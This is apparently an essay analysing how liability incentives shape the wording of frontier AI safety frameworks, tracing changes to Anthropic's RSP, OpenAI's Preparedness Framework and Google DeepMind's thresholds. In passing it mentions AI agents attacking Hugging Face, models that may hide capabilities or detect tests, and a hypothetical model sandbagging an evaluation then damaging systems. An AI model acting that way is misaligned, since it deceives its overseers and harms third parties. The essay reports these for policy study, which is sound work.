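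The last row reverses the incentive. If a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have left the matter so open, vague wording would carry its own risk. In the example, that risk only has to raise q(vague) by 2.5 percentage points to make the two options equal. Ramakrishnan suggests something similar in his proposed malfunction doctrine, where a court might find a malfunction when a model goes against its developer's specific intentions, or intentions the developer was negligent not to have. Without the negligence part, a developer could protect itself by never forming clear intentions. He is writing about how models behave, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a missing safety rule.

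This rule would work best where a specific precaution was obviously available, such as disconnecting a test machine from the internet. It would be harder to apply to a capability threshold that nobody yet knows how to measure, because vague wording might be the honest choice. The plaintiff would also have to prove that clearer wording would have prevented the harm.

### The value of having something to show

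The main objection to the liability explanation is that careful companies benefit from a detailed record. A developer that can show what it promised, what it tested and what it found has a better defence than one that can only say it acted responsibly. OpenAI used this kind of defence in its November 2025 answer to the *Raine* complaint, saying that its testing of GPT-4o before release was thorough and covered users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

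The complaint in *Raine* also shows how a plaintiff can use a company's plans against it. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. The allegation is damaging partly because OpenAI had planned to take longer. Each side uses OpenAI's testing programme to support its account of how careful the company was, though these are the parties' claims and not a court's findings.

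The reply has a weakness as an argument for hard commitments. OpenAI's defence relied on tests it said it had run, and a developer can keep good records of its tests while promising little in advance. For a company that cares only about lawsuits, the best combination may be a vague framework and extensive records of favourable results. An advance promise adds some credibility because it shows that the developer did not choose its tests afterwards to suit the results. Whether that credibility is worth the risk of a broken promise depends again on d.

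Keeping a promise that goes beyond normal industry practice may also give a developer little legal protection. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that developers are liable under current law only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. In its example, OpenAI does all the standard testing before it releases GPT-5, and someone then bypasses the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably escape liability even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If that is right, a developer gets most of its protection from following industry practice. Breaking a more ambitious promise could still embarrass it, so a cautious lawyer would want to soften the most ambitious commitments first.

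Lawmakers could increase the credit. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers a compromise in which companies or a standards body set best practices, and any developer that meets them is effectively safe from liability. If a hard commitment matched those practices and q(complied) fell to zero, its cost in the example would drop to $3.5 million, and a developer could depart from it up to 43% of the time before vague wording became cheaper. But the protection would come from meeting the industry standard, regardless of what the developer's own framework promised. If companies wrote that standard, they would have a reason to make it easy to meet, and the pressure for loose wording would shift to the standard.

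Hard commitments may also have legal advantages outside injury suits. METR argued early on that specific commitments made in advance can reduce resistance from a developer's stakeholders, including lawsuits. An investor who objects to a costly pause has a weaker complaint if the company announced beforehand exactly when it would pause. In the original example, a hard commitment that saved more than $500,000 in such disputes would be cheaper overall.

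### Strict liability and harms too large to pay for

The wording of a commitment matters much less under strict liability, where the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

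Suppose that under strict liability victims won 80% of their suits, whatever the framework said. Vague wording and a hard commitment that didn't change behaviour would both cost $16 million. A hard commitment that cut the chance of harm to 0.8% would cost $12.8 million. This $3.2 million saving is four times what the same commitment would save under negligence, so strict liability would remove the reward for vagueness and increase the reward for commitments that make harm less likely.

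Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, gives reasons to think the effect would be less complete. Evidence of carelessness would still matter under strict liability because it can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Developers would also have an even stronger reason to avoid evidence that their models cause harm, since plaintiffs who can prove causation would have most of what they need to win. A developer might therefore no longer worry about how its promises are worded, but worry more about the evidence in its logs.

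His other objection concerns harms larger than the developer's assets. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can spend $10 million on basic safety, which leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe, $50 million on an advanced regime, which leaves 0.5%, or $200 million on a comprehensive one, which leaves 0.1%. If it had to pay for all the damage, the comprehensive regime would be the cheapest, with an expected cost of $400 million including safety spending. But because it can lose only $5 billion, its expected costs under strict liability are $60 million for basic safety, $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so it would choose basic safety.

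Under a negligence rule, that developer has another reason to take care, because a jury might clear it altogether. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's general counsel could argue for better testing and safeguards on the ground that following best practice might save the company from bankruptcy.

The same limit on assets shrinks the incentive to write vaguely about catastrophes. With the original percentages and a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, vague wording would save the developer $50 million if it could pay in full, but $1.25 million if it had only $5 billion. Hyperdimensional adds that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme harms, because managers tend to put such risks aside. Managers who ignore these risks when planning precautions may also ignore them when approving a framework's wording.

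To address harms too large to compensate, Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, which injures 100 of them at a cost of $10 million. If deploying the system had also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, he would add $2 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of that risk. He acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation.

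If courts adopted this proposal without strict liability, the developer would have more reason to word its promises vaguely. Total damages in the drug trial case would rise from $10 million to $2.01 billion. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected saving from vague wording would rise from $2,500 to about $500,000, because much more money would depend on whether the jury found the developer negligent. Under strict liability, the same damages would give the developer a strong reason to prevent the accident and little reason to weaken its promises.

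Weil also suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with requirements that grow with the dangerous capabilities of their models. An insurer would want evidence of safety before selling a policy and might charge a developer more if its framework left everything to its own judgement. The developer would then pay more every year for vague wording, even if its models never hurt anyone.

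Ramakrishnan considers other changes that legislatures could make, including extra damages against a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Loosening its own framework would not protect a developer from that rule, because the standard is what rivals do. He doubts that any change to liability can fully correct the incentives that liability creates, and he wants independent parties to have legal power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. A regulator with that power could also require specific commitments, so developers would no longer decide alone whether to use firm or vague wording.

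## Goals and judgement in place of requirements

If the risk of lawsuits leads developers to make vaguer commitments, each new version of a framework should leave more to the company's judgement. Anthropic's policy moved that way in both of its large rewrites, in October 2024 and February 2026. The four smaller revisions since then fit the prediction less well, because they loosened some promises and tightened others. The February rewrite also committed Anthropic to publish regular reports on the dangers of its models, which would be an odd choice if its main worry was being sued.

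### From figures to arguments

The first RSP's testing rules required Anthropic to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, meaning attempts to draw out a model's full ability, and to keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the next capability threshold. Version 2.0 replaced both figures, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Testers instead had to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

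Only Anthropic knew how much compute its testers used, so the public could not have verified the 1% figure, though a plaintiff with the test records could have checked it by division. Under the new wording, the plaintiff needs an expert on how hard an adversary would try, and Anthropic can call an expert who disagrees. The revision therefore made a breach harder to prove in court but changed little for the public, as the liability explanation predicts. However, Anthropic may have made the change to address weaknesses in its testing, which its review of its first year under the policy had just found.

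### The four parts of version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment that earlier versions contained. The new policy has four parts, which bind the company to different degrees.

- Unilateral commitments cover what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do. Most are procedures, such as keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, protecting staff who report violations and paying for an outside compliance review roughly once a year.
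- Industry-wide recommendations describe what every frontier developer should do at each capability threshold. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a separate, changeable list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress in public.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, set out what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards it has in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

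The policy's most demanding safety tests are in the recommendations. For an AI system that could automate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a "strong argument" that even users backed by a leading state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not guarantee that such advanced AI will be safe.

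Some firm promises about safeguards survived. To stop people with basic technical training from making chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic has promised to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The details of the filters may change, but an outsider with suitable access could check that the new filter is no weaker than the old one.

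A non-binding goal can also be more exact than a binding rule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal of having, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company had "moderate confidence" of success. In October it announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. Anyone can check the announcement against the deadline, but Anthropic judged whether the system's findings were more substantial than the bounty participants'.

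Version 3.0 of the RSP also no longer covers every legal requirement, and leaves the definitions in laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 to separate compliance documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, somebody harmed by a model that Anthropic used only internally would find more to quote in the voluntary RSP than in the framework written for regulators.

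### What changed after version 3.0

Counting the elements of a framework shows little about how firm its commitments are. METR's 2025 survey counts twelve frameworks with deployment safeguards. That total includes both xAI's, which lists measures it "may utilize", and OpenAI's, which rules out releasing a model without safeguards. Comparing matching passages from successive versions of a framework is more informative. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy, but not for 3.0, the largest rewrite. The table compares wording from versions 3.0 and 3.4, except for the threshold on automated research, where the earlier phrase comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors.

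| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording in 3.4 | What an outsider could check | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of Risk Reports | "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" | "We will solicit comprehensive internal feedback" | Before, whether separate reviewers responded; now, whether Anthropic asked | Looser |
| Staff who see the unredacted report | "Anthropic's regular-clearance staff" | "at least 200" employees | A headcount instead of a whole class of staff | More exact, but a smaller promise |
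| Cuts to the public report | "aim to minimize redactions" | Same aim, plus "disclose the existence of each redaction" | Whether the report discloses every cut | Firmer |
| Choice of outside reviewers | "In consultation with the Board and LTBT" | "obtain the approval of the LTBT" | Whether the trust approved | Firmer |
| Safeguards in a Risk Report | "mitigations we are implementing" | "have implemented as of the coverage date" | Whether a safeguard existed on a given day | Firmer |
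| Help with novel weapons | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | How a model compares with a specialist | More exact, but asks more of the model |
| Automated research | Trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | Trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Little in either case | Harder to trigger |

The firmer passages concern how Anthropic reports and who oversees the reports. In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the central judgement of whether a risk assessment is adequate. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust, which are also part of the company's own governance, must approve too.

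The weapons threshold became more specific. Version 3.4 describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, puts the number of specialists in the hundreds and compares the model's help with that of the best AI of 2023. It also covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 required far more damage than that. A company that wanted to give plaintiffs less to work with is unlikely to have added such detail, although fewer models may cross a threshold that requires more help from the model.

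### A number that did not settle the question

The threshold for automated AI research looks like the firmest commitment in the policy because it contains a number. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

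The hard part is choosing the ordinary rate. Version 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could at least try to measure. Version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research, a hypothetical rate that the company is best placed to estimate. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest progress Anthropic had observed without that help over at least three generations of models. The definition is now longer and more careful, but an outsider needs more private data to apply it.

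Experts with unusual access still disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". METR's Ajeya Cotra leaned the other way, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's wider study estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

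On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's overall pace. The word "expect", which Anthropic added in version 3.1, made the commitment looser but also more cautious here, because it allowed the company to act before the evidence was complete.

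The date of the decision mattered because the policy requires Anthropic to obtain outside review of every section of a Risk Report if the report covers models above this threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. If Anthropic had decided in July that it had crossed the threshold, the whole August report could have needed such a review. METR reviewed the section on automated research under a separate arrangement, so the public did get an outside opinion on that part.

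### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. The second version, from April 2025, replaced that cut-off with the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

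An outsider could more easily compare a published score with a release decision than judge whether safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI awarded the scores, so the first framework also depended on its judgement. The difference would matter most in court if OpenAI had released a model that its own staff rated high risk. Under the first framework, the rating alone would have shown that OpenAI broke its rule, while under the second the plaintiff would have to show that the safeguards were too weak.

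OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. When OpenAI placed Astra above the Critical threshold two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 update. The classification works against OpenAI in one respect, because a developer that declares a model Critical can no longer argue that the strictest part of its framework did not apply. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra required stronger safeguards.

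Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, the company's governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The safety case resembles the "strong argument" in Anthropic's recommendations, but Google DeepMind applies the test to its own releases. At all three companies, insiders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and no framework gives an outside body a veto.

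### How a plaintiff would attack each kind of wording

A broken promise is easiest for a plaintiff to prove when the company promised to do a specific thing by a specific date. Version 3 of the RSP makes several promises like this, including the deadline for Risk Reports, and most of them concern publication. A late report would embarrass Anthropic, but a victim would struggle to show that it caused an injury. The firmest language therefore covers duties that carry little risk in court. A cautious lawyer would write the policy this way, but so would a company that controls when it publishes and cannot be sure that its safeguards will work.

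Evaluative words such as "strong", "adequate" and "sufficiently" protect a company best when its own experts agreed with its decision. In a lawsuit, both sides would need expert witnesses to dispute whether the company had met such a standard. The company would argue that it followed its process and reached a reasonable view, and the plaintiff would ask for the internal comments on the draft. Under Anthropic's procedure, those comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, so if an employee had warned that the argument was weak, the plaintiff could show that the people who approved it had received the warning.

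Forecasts give somewhat more protection. Anthropic "expects" to meet its recommendations on amateur chemical and biological weapons continuously, but says that it cannot offer guarantees against attackers who adapt, so it has broken no promise if an attacker gets through. A plaintiff would look for evidence of when the company stopped believing the forecast. For example, if staff messages from March showed that they knew the filters no longer worked, and the company kept selling the model until June, those messages would matter far more than the word "expect".

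Calling a precaution a goal helps the company argue that it was aiming above ordinary care, which in New York could keep the missed goal out of the case. The plaintiff would use the goal to prove that the precaution was feasible. Anthropic's note on its red-teaming goal would help the plaintiff, since it described a technical path that Anthropic believed should succeed if executed well. The company could cite the same note's warning that progress on a research problem is hard to predict.

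When a commitment depends on the company's own finding, as in "if we determine", the obligation doesn't begin until the company makes that finding. The obvious argument against the company is that it should have made the finding sooner. An outside review concluding that the threshold had plausibly been crossed earlier would support this argument, though METR's finding that the risk was low would help the company's defence.

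Commitments with permissive wording, such as xAI's "may utilize", are the hardest to break, but they can still show that a company knew of a precaution and had it available.

This protection is also limited because engineers need precise instructions even if the public framework has none. Moving a precise rule from a published policy to an internal one hides it from the press and rivals, but may not keep it from a court, since a plaintiff could seek it just as earlier plaintiffs sought company manuals. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. If staff later skipped one of those standards, a plaintiff could cite it even if it had never appeared in the RSP.

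### Risk Reports as evidence

Version 2.0 had already introduced internal reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries. Risk Reports go further by requiring Anthropic to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, list the goals it missed and note where its practice departed from the previous report. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. A plaintiff could present that explanation as proof that the company understood the danger and went ahead.

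The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what a lawyer would find. Under limitations, Anthropic warns that its models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and may detect tests more often than it thinks. The report also covers sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems during training and tests. If a model later hid its abilities during a test and then damaged another company's computers, Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen this.

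The reports add detail and dates to the threats that Anthropic's frameworks already described. A general statement that AI might assist hackers shows that the company knew of a broad danger, but a report on a particular monitoring system's weaknesses, written two months before that system failed, could support a claim for punitive damages. The change in table wording from "are implementing" to "have implemented as of the coverage date" adds to the legal risk, because it turns a description of ongoing work into a factual claim that a plaintiff can check against the company's records.

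The reports would help the defence as well. The August edition argues that unknown severe misalignment, meaning hidden and dangerous aims across a model's behaviour, is very unlikely, and that the company would probably contain much of the harm if it existed. A jury might decide that the company looked hard for problems and reached a defensible conclusion. Anthropic also has some room to change what it describes, because the policy requires it to keep its practice in line with the report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore change a safeguard and still comply by disclosing the change. Disclosure would answer a claim that Anthropic broke its promise, but a plaintiff could still argue that the change was careless.

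A company trying only to reduce its tort exposure would have dropped the hard commitments without promising these reports. Dropping the commitments removed evidence that helps to prove breach, but the reports add evidence that helps to prove what Anthropic knew. A legal motive may still explain particular clauses, but it is a poor explanation for the rewrite as a whole.

Redactions reduce legal exposure less than they appear to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" of METR's study and made it harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public Risk Report understated the acceleration shown in the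 private one. A court can order a company to produce a confidential document under a protective order, which limits who may read it. The plaintiff's lawyers could then compare the two versions. At least 200 employees will also have seen the unredacted one.

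## Thresholds and pause commitments that were removed or redrawn

A developer worried about lawsuits could also remove a threshold. A rule requiring a company to stop at a stated level of danger would be especially useful to a plaintiff, so if liability explains the changes, such rules should be among the first removed. Anthropic has removed several since 2023, including its pause commitment. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework but kept a demanding threshold that Astra later reached, and Google DeepMind added thresholds.

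The table lists Anthropic's main changes to its policy, based on the policy's own changelog and earlier versions. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. Higher numbers mean stricter safeguards.

| Date | Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Model autonomy | 50% success on listed tasks triggers ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing | Duty removed |
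| March 2025 | Planning the next level | Define ASL-4 tests "before we first train ASL-3 models" | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Duty removed |
| March 2025 | Help for state weapons programmes | No separate threshold | Threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced programmes | Threshold added |
| March 2025 | Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Clarified |
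| May 2025 | Insiders outside ASL-3 security | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | Duty narrowed |
| February 2026 | Pause | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Required delays depend on rivals | Duty removed |
| February 2026 | Lower research threshold | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | None | Duty removed |
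| February 2026 | Higher research threshold | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Clarified |
| February 2026 | Theft by states | ASL-4 security required "at minimum" at the higher research threshold | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" recommended to the industry | Duty moved |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | Threshold for systems that could plausibly raise the odds of catastrophe | Threshold added |

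### The promise to stop training

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build more powerful models before it could comply with the safety procedures they required. It would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out how dangerous the model was.

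- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them.

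Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

By version 2.2, Anthropic allowed itself temporary safeguards that gave the same level of assurance, which made a long pause less likely. It still promised to stop training a new model that matched one needing ASL-3 security if that security wasn't in place. Version 3.0 has no such rule. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally. In version 3.4, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where the policy doesn't require a delay, but a plaintiff could hardly prove that it had failed to do so.

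People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called the old pause commitments "implied", though GovAI notes that others consider them stronger. Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

The weaker reading relies on the exceptions and on Anthropic's power to amend its own policy. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened that exception in 2024. The board could also approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI had always thought the company was unlikely to pause.

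But "commit to pause" is an explicit promise, and in a 2023 footnote Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were already dangerous. "Implied" better describes the commitments for levels above ASL-3, because Anthropic had not defined the safeguards those levels would need. Even for those levels, Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached a threshold.

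Anthropic never invoked the emergency exception to escape the commitment. In version 3.0, it justified the change by describing a race in which a responsible developer stops and the others carry on, which it said "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed the commitment before it had to choose whether to keep it. This timing fits the liability explanation, since the risk of being sued gives a company most reason to drop promises it expects to break. It fits equally well with GovAI's view that a company should be honest about what it won't do, which would hold even if nobody could sue.

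### Safety levels and the figures attached to them

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It defined ASL-2 for its models at the time and ASL-3 for the next stage of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. That way, the company would always have rules for the next model without writing every level at the start.

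The March 2025 revision ended that promise. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so planning one level ahead added complexity. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which would have triggered the original deadline for defining ASL-4. In Version 3.0, Anthropic stopped specifying future levels, saying that fixed lists of controls were "overly rigid". It still uses the ASL labels for protections it already has. As GovAI points out, Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so the revisions mostly removed a duty to write rules.

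The autonomy threshold was a harder commitment because a test score would have triggered it automatically. Under the 2023 version, a model that succeeded on 50% of a published list of tasks would have required ASL-3 protections. In October 2024, after concluding that the abilities being tested did not justify ASL-3, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would lead to further testing and faster preparation. A developer that still had the original threshold and reached the same conclusion during a lawsuit would have had to explain why it ignored its own trigger.

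Anthropic also loosened the requirements of ASL-3. The 2023 version barred deployment until thorough red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, found no risk of catastrophe. That standard was probably impossible to meet, since one successful attack might have violated it. Version 2.2 instead required evidence that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Experts would disagree about how often an attack must succeed to count as consistent.

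The 2023 policy also required Anthropic or its customers to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, while version 2.2 required only "any necessary retention of logs". Plaintiffs could use such logs to show which model a criminal had used. Without a fixed period, a victim who discovers an attack three weeks later can't be sure the policy required anyone to keep the logs. Anthropic described the wider set of changes as a move from prescribed measures to outcomes, which would let it adapt as safeguards improved.

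Anthropic also changed what it means by "catastrophic". In 2023, its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.0, they are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company says it does not use any statutory definition. Preventing an accident that killed 3,000 people was clearly within the 2023 policy's purpose, but under version 3.0 the company could argue that such an accident was not the kind of harm it wrote the policy to prevent. That argument has limited the use of company rules in Massachusetts.

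### Two research thresholds become one

Anthropic's March 2025 revision set two thresholds for automated AI research. At the lower one, the company needed ASL-3 security and had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. At the higher one, it also had to protect the model's weights from state-level attackers.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. It kept the test of two years of progress in one year, which GovAI says is how Anthropic had already interpreted the higher threshold. Anthropic no longer promises to produce the affirmative case, although it recommends that the whole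 industry make a similar argument at the remaining threshold.

Anthropic was already writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 along with the February decision. Those reports could give a plaintiff much of what an affirmative case would have contained. Although the timing would suit a company that wanted to avoid admitting it had crossed a threshold, dropping the requirement mainly freed Anthropic from having to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

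Anthropic gave another reason for the rewrite, according to GovAI's summary. Crossing a threshold under the old policy would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. A lawsuit could add to that expense, but the incentive would exist without one.

Version 3.4 sets two alternative tests for the remaining threshold: the doubling in the speed of AI progress, or Anthropic's models being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is much harder to meet than the 2025 test, which a model could have met by replacing a single entry-level researcher. In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that it would not count as a doubling if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before, because the trend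 might just continue. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without meeting this part of the definition.

### Thieves outside the security standard

The first ASL-3 standard aimed to make model weights unlikely to be stolen by non-state attackers and expensive for states to steal. By version 2.2, Anthropic had excluded from the standard state programmes that specifically targeted the company and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It reasoned that an ASL-3 model wouldn't add much to what such attackers could already do. Protection against them would come with ASL-4.

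Version 3.0 moved that stronger protection into the industry recommendations, where Anthropic suggests security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. At the research threshold, Anthropic itself commits to carrying out ambitious security projects, but doesn't promise that they will succeed. The change removed a promise about future models, which could have been very costly to keep, but did not weaken any protection the company already had.

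The May 2025 amendment to the ASL-3 standard took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic kept controls against "basic" insider risk, which comes from people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access permanently or could request it for a limited time, and who therefore included the employees best placed to steal a model.

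Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. That reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

Suppose an engineer with access to the weights sells them to a criminal gang, which uses the model to attack a hospital. Before the amendment, an injured patient could have argued that Anthropic had failed to meet a standard that covered the engineer. After the amendment, Anthropic could cite the footnote to argue that it had never promised to protect the weights from such employees. But the footnote would also show that Anthropic had identified them as a separate risk, and the patient could still argue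 that reasonable care required better controls on them.

### Persuasion and the Critical level at OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 version kept thresholds only at the High and Critical levels. METR lists that version's categories as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and product use, so it no longer had a level of persuasive ability that would block a release.

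Of OpenAI's old risk categories, persuasion is the closest to the claims in the chatbot suits, and OpenAI dropped it four months before the *Raine* complaint. OpenAI may have had a legal motive, but the dates alone are weak evidence of one. The category mainly covered a model's power to change people's beliefs, so a family suing over a suicide would have had trouble showing that OpenAI wrote it to prevent that harm.

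OpenAI also changed its treatment of Critical models. Under the 2023 framework, it could not develop a model further if the model's risk remained Critical after safeguards. In the 2025 version, a capability is Critical if it creates a real risk of severe harm by a route with no close precedent. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

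When OpenAI placed Astra at this level for cybersecurity in September 2026, the framework did not require the company to abandon the model. The older rule might not have required that either, since it also depended on the risk left after safeguards. In a lawsuit, much would depend on dates. If Astra had reached the threshold in June and the required safeguards had not been ready until August, a plaintiff injured in July would have a specific rule to cite. OpenAI would probably reply that it couldn't have recognised any earlier that Astra had reached the threshold.

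Anthropic has no equivalent threshold. Its 2023 policy required red-teamers to test for cyberattacks, among other dangers, before an ASL-3 deployment. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them, and version 3.0 omitted them without explanation. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think that cyber operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A cyber threshold would be especially useful to plaintiffs suing over AI agents that break into computer systems. The omission is therefore among the changes that the liability explanation fits best, although the 2025 policy had no firm cyber rule left to remove.

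### Thresholds that developers added

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's survey, the framework also covers threats from misalignment, machine learning research, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

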